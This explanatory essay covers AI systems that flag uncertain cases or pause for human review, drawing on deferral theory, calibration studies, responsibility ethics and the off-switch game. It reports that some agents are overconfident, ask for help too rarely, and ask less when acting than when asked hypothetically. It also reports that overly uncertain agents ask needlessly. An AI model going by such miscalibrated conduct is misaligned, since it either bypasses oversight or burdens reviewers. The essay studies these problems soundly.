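# When an AI Flags Uncertainty and Asks for Human Review: Agency, Responsibility and the Quality of Joint Decisions

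## What it means for an AI to ask for review

Some AI systems decide the cases they can handle with confidence and pass the rest to a person. Others work through a long task and pause to ask a question or get permission. Both send a *review request*, or *flag*, which marks a case that the system is unsure about and that a person, the *reviewer*, should decide or check. Researchers have studied these requests in kidney allocation, drug prescribing, unemployment benefits and computer programming. Computer scientists mostly ask when a system should hand a case over, while psychologists, philosophers and lawyers ask how the handover affects the reviewer.

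### One request from start to finish

An office that assesses claims for unemployment benefit might use an AI system that gives each claim an answer, such as "eligible", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (the figures here are invented). If the office sets a *threshold* of 0.90, the system decides a claim that scores 0.97 without human review, which makes it an *unflagged case*. A claim that scores 0.71 is below the threshold, so the software puts it in a queue for an officer to review and decide.

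Flagging claims by confidence score works only if the system is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. With a calibrated system, the office can expect at most one error in ten among its unflagged claims, and probably far fewer, since many will score well above 0.90. If the system is overconfident, and only 80% of its answers at 0.95 are right, many wrong answers will score above the threshold and never be flagged to an officer. Even a perfectly calibrated system will leave some errors unflagged. Of 1,000 claims it scores at 0.97, about 30 will be wrong.

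Michigan's automated unemployment system lacked such a step. In 2015, according to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), it falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Its designers had given it no way of detecting when a file held too little information to support a finding, so it issued one anyway. Adding a threshold would have fixed this only if the confidence score also dropped when evidence was missing.

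Working systems can use a subtler rule than a single cut-off. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that acts only when the uncertainty in its predictions could not change the preferred action. A prediction can be quite uncertain and still need no reviewer if every plausible value leads to the same choice. On American allocation records from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025, the system resolved 93.5% of placement decisions and deferred 6.5% "to a human or a more complex model", so a deferred case may not reach a person.

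### Who holds the final decision

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three arrangements, which people often confuse.

In the first, the AI advises on every case and a person decides every case. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, built their experiments on COMPAS, a tool of this kind that American courts consult in bail decisions. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending or failing to appear. A developer could print a confidence figure beside the risk score, and a careful judge would rely less on a score with low confidence, but the judge would make the final decision either way.

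The second arrangement is *deferral*, in which the AI decides some cases alone and passes the others to a human reviewer. If the kidney system ran real allocations this way, it would make the final decision on more than nine in ten placements, and the reviewer would decide the rest. Whoever sets the deferral rule also matters, because they determine in advance which cases a person will see.

The third involves an *AI agent*, a system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The agent stops partway through a task, either to clarify what the user wants or to get approval for a step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of clarification in agents built on large language models. Before each action, the prompt makes the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much the user's instructions leave open. A 0 means that the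 goal allows exactly one correct solution, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set value, the agent must ask. The rating measures doubt about what the user wants, not about whether an answer is correct, and even a very capable agent may not know which of two flights someone would prefer.

Requests for approval need not involve doubt of any kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule for when an agent should escalate to a person:

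$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\;\text{or}\;\; \text{the action is irreversible} \;\;\text{or}\;\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau$ is the confidence threshold and $B$ is the amount the agent may spend on its own. Only the first clause concerns confidence, so under the second, an agent that is almost certain it should delete a folder still has to ask for review.

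When an agent stops to ask, the user decides the question it raises, and the agent decides everything else until it next stops. This division can vary widely within one product, as it does in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the agent needs permission to run commands or edit files, and the user can halt it at any time. Users can also switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13% and seeking approval before an action for 11%. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may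 not be stopping at the right moments. When the agent offers a choice between approaches, the user has real control over which one is chosen but less over which ones are offered.

An agent can sometimes keep working after it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a model in which one person serves many agents and is available only now and then. While a question is pending, the agent continues with steps that do not depend on the answer. If it first finds the missing information in existing records, the question is withdrawn and the person never rules on it.

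### Doubt and detection

"Flag" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and the kidney paper contains both. Its system defers a case when its predictions are too uncertain to act on. The paper also proposes using AI to "flag" kidneys at risk of delayed or failed placement, so that they can be allocated out of sequence, past candidates higher on the waiting list. This second kind of flag reports a finding about the kidney rather than uncertainty, so *detection alert* is a better name for it.

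Detection alerts and uncertainty flags require different work from a person. A detection alert makes a claim, such as that a kidney may go to waste, and the person checks whether it is true. An uncertainty flag comes with a weak answer or none, so the person has to work the case out. Silence from a detector means that the software found nothing, whereas silence from a deferring system means that the software has already decided. Several experiments on how people respond to flags tested only detection alerts, so their results may not apply to uncertainty flags. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), for example, people monitored a simulated delivery drone, and a sound marked the moment when it entered a critical situation, such as bad weather, and control passed to them. The sound signalled a hazard, not how sure the software was.

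### Control, and the feeling of it

In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) use *agency* to mean who controls a process, by deciding how to proceed, and who is responsible for making the decision. Agency in this sense is a fact about how the work is arranged. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, which a person can have without having agency.

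The drone experiment comes close to showing this. Its 274 participants faced ten critical situations, each with six possible actions, and the software let them select from six, four, two or one of these. In the last situation, every action ended in a crash. Participants with at least two options still felt more responsible than those with one, and saw a stronger causal link between themselves and the crash. Having six options rather than two made no detectable difference. However, participants gave their ratings in a single questionnaire at the end, after nine situations in which the right choice saved the drone, so the ratings may partly reflect control that people had earlier.

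### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" is even more ambiguous than "agency". Lima and colleagues distinguish eight senses of the word, four of which matter most here. *Causal responsibility* is a person's or system's share in causing an outcome. *Blameworthiness* is deserving blame for that outcome. *Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify the decision. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake.

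A person can cause something without being to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, and it is doubtful that they deserve blame. A person can also be unable to answer for a judgement they have put their name to. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that academics who use AI to help review papers may include a machine-written criticism if they have assessed it independently and can defend it. An academic who submits a score they cannot explain is unable to answer for it, and a benefits officer who approves the system's suggested answer on a flagged claim without assessing it is in much the same position.

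The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how all four can differ. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how in June 2009 ice blocked the sensors that measure the aircraft's speed. The autopilot could not work without reliable readings, so primary control passed to the pilots amid alarms. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The ice, the sensors and the crew's actions all helped cause the crash, but blame for it has shifted. For years Air France and Airbus pointed to pilot error. In May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge placed the pilots' actions within a longer causal chain, without denying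 that they contributed.

In 2023, a lower court had already acknowledged the companies' civil liability while acquitting them of the crime (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). The crew could explain nothing, so answerability fell to the companies, which had to account in court for gaps in training and a slow response to known sensor faults. Both said they would appeal the later guilty verdict (AP, 2026, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*), so the criminal question remains open.

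### What blame requires

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually set for blame. The person must have had adequate control over what they did (the *control condition*) and been suitably aware of it (the *knowledge condition*). The entry lists four things this awareness may have to cover: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Philosophers dispute the details, including whether awareness of alternatives is needed.

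In its running example, John presses what he takes for a light switch in a gym and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance would seem to excuse him if he hadn't thrown away the instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for it. Similarly, an officer who clears forty flagged claims without opening the files is responsible for not knowing what is in them. But if the software displayed only the claimant's name and an "approve" button, its designers are largely responsible for the officer's ignorance.

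A harder case is the officer who learned in training that flagged claims often lack wage records but did not think of it late on a Friday. Some philosophers require the relevant belief to be conscious at the time, which would excuse this officer. Others think a dormant belief is enough, since otherwise people could escape blame by not thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mentions a minority view that knowledge is a component of control. On that view, a reviewer who has the final say but lacks the facts also lacks full control.

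### What a request gives, and what it moves

A review request affects both conditions. Before the flag, no officer knows about the claim or can decide it. Afterwards, one officer knows that the case is doubtful and has a choice to make. This appears to answer the worry about a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which blame seems fitting although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

But the request also gives that officer a hard case, and people tend to make mistakes on hard cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases and defers 65 of them, the same share as in the kidney study, all to one reviewer. If the system is wrong on 3% of the cases it keeps and the reviewer is wrong on 30% of the deferred cases (both rates are invented), the system makes about 28 mistakes and the reviewer about 20. Comparing error rates would make the reviewer look ten times worse, even though the reviewer made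 fewer mistakes and saw only the cases that the system could not settle.

There are signs that responsibility passes to the reviewer along with the case. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), an analysis of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, argues that entries which stress efficiency over limitations leave officers to resolve the edge cases, and shift responsibility onto them "without naming it as such". This analysis interprets official descriptions and does not measure what happens to the officers. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) measured responsibility in a survey about an AI that issues prescriptions. Respondents rated responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 5. When the AI had escalated and the clinician had agreed with it, they assigned the clinician only 0.16 points more responsibility if the AI had been unsure than if it had been confident. The paper interprets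 this gap as clinicians accepting more responsibility when they can exercise real judgement under acknowledged uncertainty, which is how the knowledge condition ought to work. The gap would also fit a less welcome explanation, that the warning mainly serves to show afterwards that the clinician had been told.

Which account fits a workplace depends largely on what the reviewer could have done with the warning. An officer with an hour, the whole file and the authority to overrule the system has real control over the decision, while one with forty seconds and a queue has mostly nominal control. Elish calls someone in the second officer's position a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

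## Choosing which cases the AI hands over

The officer with forty seconds and a queue got those cases because of a rule written in advance. Most such rules weigh the harm the AI would probably do by deciding a case alone against the drawbacks of involving a person. They differ mainly in their assumptions about that person.

### Chow's rule

The oldest version comes from pattern recognition, the field concerned with sorting inputs such as images into classes. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may *reject* a case, meaning that it declines to classify it. Each rejection has a fixed cost $c$, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, deciding has an expected cost of $1-p$ and rejecting costs $c$. So the system should reject when

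$$1 - p > c, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < 1 - c$$

When $c$ is 0.2, five rejections are as bad as one error, so the system should decide only when it is more than 80% sure. The threshold therefore depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. An office that sets its threshold at 0.90 is implicitly treating a rejection as one tenth as bad as an error.

The rule needs less precise probabilities than it seems to. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when $c$ is 0.2 it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the system decides either way. It only has to be right about which side of 0.8 the case falls on. But if its probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000)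 showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a scan reader that was overconfident only about benign results could have a stricter threshold for "benign" than for "tumour".

*Sem-Detect* (2026) gives figures for the trade-off. Its classifier sorts academic peer reviews into those written by a person, those written by AI, and those refined by a language model. Without a confidence threshold, a review that scores 0.51 for AI and 0.48 for human counts as AI-written, though that margin is too thin to justify accusing anyone. Correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.91 and incorrect ones 0.72, so a threshold can catch many of the errors. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier handled 79% of reviews and was right about 94.7% of those. Out of 1,000 reviews, a person would check about 210, and the classifier would mislabel about 42 of the rest without anyone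 checking them.

### What learning to defer adds

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, as if the reviewer were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that this is a special case of a more general problem, in which the reviewer's expected loss can vary from case to case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind, so under Chow's rule it would hand those cases over to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Conversely, where the doctor is very strong, the model should hand over even cases about which it is fairly sure.

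Madras and colleagues call their approach *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the ideal rule for a system in which every error counts the same and review is free. The AI should defer whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the reviewer's. They also allow for a cost of consulting the reviewer, and with that included the rule becomes

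$$\text{defer} \iff e_{\text{AI}}(x) > e_{\text{rev}}(x) + c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $e_{\text{AI}}(x)$ is the chance that the AI gets it wrong, $e_{\text{rev}}(x)$ is the chance that the reviewer does, and $c(x)$ is the cost of the review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the reviewer never errs and every review costs the same, this reduces to Chow's rule.

The hard part is estimating $e_{\text{rev}}(x)$, because the reviewer may have information that the AI lacks, and the AI has to predict when that information will help without seeing it. Mozannar and Sontag learn this from samples of the reviewer's past decisions. They also argue against training the AI first and adding the comparison afterwards. In their toy example there are two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The AI is a very simple model that can separate answers only with a straight line.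 If it trains on all the cases, the line is a compromise that probably suits neither group. When training takes the expert into account, the AI leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one properly.

An AI built like this needs an available reviewer because it has never learned the cases it hands over. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) object that standard methods assume a fixed set of experts, whereas clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. Their method keeps learning as experts come and go, but it receives feedback only on whether the chosen decider was right. It must therefore sometimes act at random to learn about the alternatives, either by consulting an expert solely for that purpose or by giving an arbitrary answer. Hospitals seem unlikely to accept arbitrary answers.

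The comparison can also affect who gets a human decision. If a doctor is biased against a group of patients, Madras and colleagues suggest that a less biased model should defer less often on that group. The results may well be fairer, but those patients would see a doctor less often than others do, and they may never learn why.

### A thousand scans

An invented example shows how much the rule can help. An AI reads 1,000 scans and flags 100. It is right on 97% of the unflagged scans and 60% of the flagged ones. The reviewer, working without the AI, would be right on 92% of the unflagged scans and 75% of the flagged ones.

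| Who decides | Errors on 900 unflagged scans | Errors on 100 flagged scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| Reviewer alone | 72 | 25 | 97 |
| AI decides unflagged, reviewer decides flagged | 27 | 25 | 52 |

The reviewer is less accurate than the AI overall but still reduces the number of errors by 15, because the AI hands over the scans on which the reviewer is more accurate. If the reviewer's accuracy on flagged scans were 60% instead of 75%, they would make 40 errors on those scans, the total would return to 67, and the hospital would be paying for 100 reviews that didn't reduce errors.

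Even at 75%, the reviews may not be worth their cost. They prevent 15 errors, or 0.15 per review, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 15% of what an error costs. If an error costs £2,000, a review must cost less than £300.

Deferred cases are a skewed mix and harder than the ordinary workload, so the gain depends on the reviewer's accuracy on those cases. Across all 1,000 scans, the reviewer is right 90.3% of the time. A manager who applied that figure to the flagged scans would expect about 10 errors there, not 25, and would greatly overestimate the gain.

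The flags in this example follow the AI's own doubt, so learning to defer could improve on them. Suppose the 100 flagged scans are of two kinds, 50 of each, and the AI is right on 60% of both. The reviewer is right on 96% of the first kind and 54% of the second, which still averages 75%. If the AI hands over only the first kind, the reviewer makes 2 errors on those, the AI makes 20 on the second kind, and the original 27 remain. The total falls from 52 to 49, with half as many reviews.

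The burden of a review depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, one person serves many agents, so each question takes attention that another agent may need more. In the paper's model, an agent with nothing else to do should decide whether to search again or ask by comparing its number of failed searches with two thresholds. The model also implies that giving agents more work they can do independently may make them ask sooner, presumably because they then lose less by waiting for an answer. A firm that gives its agents more independent work could therefore have its staff answering more questions.

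Some organisations adjust the threshold for handing over cases to the staff available. OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can do this when it is short of customer-service agents. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) limited the share of wildlife photographs that people would review, then looked for the most accurate thresholds within that limit. Either method is a reasonable way to manage workload, but a person may then decide one case while the AI decides an identical one that arrived on a busier day.

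### When each side holds half the answer

The methods so far give each case to one decider. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show how much information this can waste. In their example, a patient belongs to one of four classes, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The AI sees only the first fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs. The doctor sees only the second, such as something in the patient's spoken history. Each fact rules out two classes and leaves two equally likely, so each decider is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because whoever gets the case still has to guess between two classes, even though the two facts together would identify the right one.

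Their alternative is for the AI to ask the expert for information, combine it with its own, and make the prediction itself. If the AI can ask about only 20% of cases, for example, the best policy is to choose the 20% where the expert's input should reduce the expected error most. These may not be the cases on which the AI is least sure, because the expert may have nothing to add on those.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had assessed each X-ray for four conditions, and the researchers used those assessments to build a simulated expert. Asking this expert for input did no better than ordinary deferral when the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, but it raised accuracy by up to about 5 points over deferral when the expert gave the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition.

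Part of that gain may come from having more doctors rather than from asking a better question, because the proportions pool the opinions of several physicians. And the combined system beat both the expert and the AI only when it consulted the expert on at least 95% of images, which saves hardly any work. The four-class example still proves what deferral can miss, but the X-ray results don't show that hospitals are missing much.

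The arrangement also reduces the doctor's role to supplying evidence, because the AI now decides even the cases where it asks for help. Giving the AI's information to the doctor instead would combine the same two facts and leave the decision with the doctor, provided the doctor could use them as well as the software does.

### Language-model confidence as a trigger

All of these rules need a reasonable estimate of the AI's chance of error. A classifier like the one in *Sem-Detect* already produces probabilities. Developers often just ask a language model how sure it is and use the number it writes.

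A model's stated confidence can be quite accurate on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, though there was only one. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so an office that upgrades its model can't assume that its old threshold still works.

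A model's stated confidence can be too low as well as too high. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*, which would lead to needless reviews. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured this excess in a project where people checked a model's reading of patients' treatment histories. The actual error among unchecked patients fell below 5% after people had reviewed about 63% of patients. If the team had relied on the model's own confidence, they would have had to review 84% to know this. A separately calibrated estimate tracked the actual error closely.

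The wording of the prompt can also affect how many cases the AI hands over. In *PRAIB* (2026), language models reviewed academic papers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They almost never gave a 1 or a 2, although human reviewers used the whole scale. GPT-5 gave a 3 in about 3% of reviews under one prompt and about 27% under another. If a conference flagged every review with a confidence of 3 or lower, changing the prompt could multiply its reviewers' workload by eight.

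Recalibration can correct only some of this. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger for review, because its score doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. The ability to separate them is called *discrimination*. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the available trade-offs between error rate and workload. It can help an office find the threshold that meets its error budget, but it doesn't make the AI better at identifying its own mistakes.

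A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of correctness in models' internal activity. The models' stated confidence followed a different internal direction, almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it much more accurate. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which an office that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

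The trigger looks weakest on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Prompting the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

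An agent's confidence also doesn't reliably become more accurate as it works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling success from failure during a programming task, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents doing research tasks often abandon one line of search for another, and that uncertainty measured partway through did little to predict failure. This matters because a request for review is most useful early, before the agent has spent hours on the wrong approach.

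Some benchmarks count an agent's requests for help instead of measuring its confidence. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs, and the agent has to discover the gap during the task. Leading agents had a tool for asking questions but rarely used it at the right time. A mid-sized model improved after training on a reward that penalised both too few and too many questions, so training can at least partly correct the problem.

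*DelegationBench* (2026) found a more awkward problem across its 156 scenarios. Every model it tested stopped to ask less often when it was carrying out a task than when it was judging whether a proposed action needed permission. A developer who tests an agent by describing situations and asking "should you check first?" will therefore get too favourable a picture. (Three computer-science students supplied the benchmark's view of when an agent ought to ask, so its standard for good judgement is itself debatable.)

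For short, repetitive cases, the AI's stated confidence can be a workable trigger for human review if the office tests it on its own cases, with its own prompt, and retests it after every model change. For long tasks, the evidence is against relying on it. A rule based on the type of action, such as asking before anything irreversible, at least doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong.

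### Doubt about what people want

A similar rule applies when an agent is unsure what its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to benefit that person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

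Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 (these figures are invented). Acting at once yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action when it was good and stop it when it was bad, which yields 6. If the person is wrong with probability $e$, asking yields

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

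This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. That is also the chance that acting would be a mistake, so the deferral rule applies again, with the person's preferences in place of a diagnosis. A person who approves everything is wrong 40% of the time, so asking them yields exactly 2, the same as if the robot had never asked. If the interruption lowers the value by 1, $e$ has to be below 0.3.

The two rules lead to different choices when the stakes are uneven. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. A robot that asks only when it is less than 85% sure will go ahead, at an average loss of 1. Asking yields $9 - 19e$, where $e$ is the probability that the person is wrong. This beats both acting and doing nothing even if the person is wrong 47% of the time, which is a good argument for sending irreversible actions to a person even when the agent is confident.

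Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For fallible people they derive a formula, on the assumption that the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

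$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\Delta$ is the advantage of asking over the robot's next best option. $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$ to them, so its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly their approval depends on the action's value. $C$ is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. Asking is therefore more useful when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on the action's value, and less useful when the person is likely to overrule a guess that the robot has good reason to hold. The paper's example of such overruling is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the problem for any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the best choice depends on five statistics.

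Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is less useful when it is made very unsure for the sake of safety, so that it asks about everything. The loss grows as the agent has more actions to choose between. The agent does best when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants.

Their proof also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and reach a different conclusion. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the 1.0 code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running the 2.0 code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because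 it crashes the machine, and +5 on version 2.0.

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off when the assistant doesn't always ask. As in the four-class example, this happens because each side has a fact that the other needs. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could refuse only the bad combinations and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Their game, like the original, ignores the demands on human attention and covers a single decision, so it probably overstates how often an agent should ask.

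### Decisions that may belong to a person regardless

Under every rule above, the AI would in principle make all the decisions once it was accurate enough. Some people will think this is wrong for certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison. Pugnana and colleagues list lack of accountability among the reasons why full automation is often undesirable, but their error rate doesn't measure accountability.

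A designer could add a penalty $h$ for every decision that no person makes, and defer when $e_{\text{AI}}(x) + h > e_{\text{rev}}(x) + c(x)$. This works if human decision-making is a good that can be weighed against others. But any finite $h$ implies that some level of accuracy would be enough to let the AI decide criminal sentences, and a person who believes that defendants have a right to a human judge will reject the formula whatever the value of $h$. More measurement won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether accuracy may be traded against the right at all.

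The case for reserving a decision for a person seems strongest when their choice is part of what makes the answer correct. Whether a patient should accept a risky operation depends on what the patient values. Software that predicted the patient's choice with 99% accuracy would still not have obtained their consent. This argument applies only to people who are able to make the choice, so it does not cover the toddler in the car.

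A scan is different, because there is either a tumour or there isn't. If the hospital in the earlier example had the reviewer decide all 1,000 scans unaided, errors would rise from 52 to 97. Patients would bear those 45 extra errors, and most of them presumably care more about a correct reading than about who made it. Sentencing and benefit decisions lie between the two. There are facts to get right, but the person affected may also have a claim to a decision from someone who can hear their objections and change their mind. A hospital or court that reserves such decisions for people should at least work out how many extra errors it is accepting.

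## Choosing what the request tells the reviewer

In the example of the thousand scans, the reviewer was right on 75% of flagged scans whatever the request contained, but real reviewers' accuracy depends partly on what they see. A request might contain only a notice that the AI has deferred, or it might also include the AI's best guess, its confidence, an explanation or the reason for its doubt. Changing the request is usually much easier than retraining the AI or finding better reviewers.

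### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues ran an early experiment on this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat set the cameras off so often that about seven in ten pictures show no animal. An AI sorted the pictures into "animal" and "no animal" and deferred on about 1% of them.

The experiment used 80 of the deferred photographs, and 198 people recruited online judged all of them. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half.

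| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56.5% |
| Notice and guess | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. The notice helped and the guess hurt, both to a statistically significant degree. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they had no data on how long people looked.

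The guess reduced accuracy most when it was wrong and appeared without the notice. Participants were right 41.9% of the time on those photographs, which is worse than chance. With the other three messages, they averaged 50.6% on the photographs the AI got wrong.

### Anchoring and shared errors

People's judgements tend to shift towards an answer they have already seen, an effect known as *anchoring*. Participants agreed with the AI 8 percentage points more often when they could see its guess. The increase was 11.6 points for judgements they were unsure about and 4.5 points for those they were confident about.

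Anchoring alone needn't make people less accurate, because a correct guess could help as much as a wrong one hurts. In this experiment, however, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people and the AI tending to err on the same photographs. When participants couldn't see the AI's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had right, but only 50.5% of those it had wrong. So a correct guess could improve at most about 34% of answers, while a wrong guess could make about 50% worse. Participants seem to have switched to the AI's guess in roughly one in six of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, so wrong guesses had a larger effect because there were more correct answers to change.

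This suggests a rough test for whether to show a guess. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy on flagged cases, $g$ the gain in the reviewer's accuracy when the guess is right, and $\ell$ the loss when it is wrong. Showing the guess changes the reviewer's overall accuracy by

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,\ell, \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad a > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

Showing the AI's guess alone raises accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess is right and lowers it by 8.7 when the guess is wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of flagged photographs. The AI was right on 50% of the flagged photographs in the experiment, but on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that more realistic rate, showing the guess alone would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

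Anchoring doesn't fully explain why the guess lowered accuracy. When participants saw both the notice and the guess, their accuracy stayed near 50% on photographs the AI got wrong, so the notice seems to have prevented the worst of the anchoring. Yet they were about 3 points less accurate overall than with the notice alone. The guess may have distracted them from the photograph, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

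Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern with other images, other uses of AI or more expert reviewers. They gave the test to two people who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the messages' other effects differed somewhat. The safest conclusion is that an office can't predict a reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases from their past unaided work, because the message changes that accuracy.

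### Adding a confidence figure or an explanation

A guess might do less harm if the reviewer could see how weak it was. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) asked 112 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $100,000. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's output and then answered again. The AI was right on 75% of the cases, about as often as the participants.

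One group saw only the AI's prediction, and its final answers were not significantly more accurate than the AI's. Three other groups also saw the AI's confidence, and all three did better than the AI. The improvement over people's own first answers came mainly when the person was unsure and the AI was confident, a case that a deferral system would rarely send to a reviewer.

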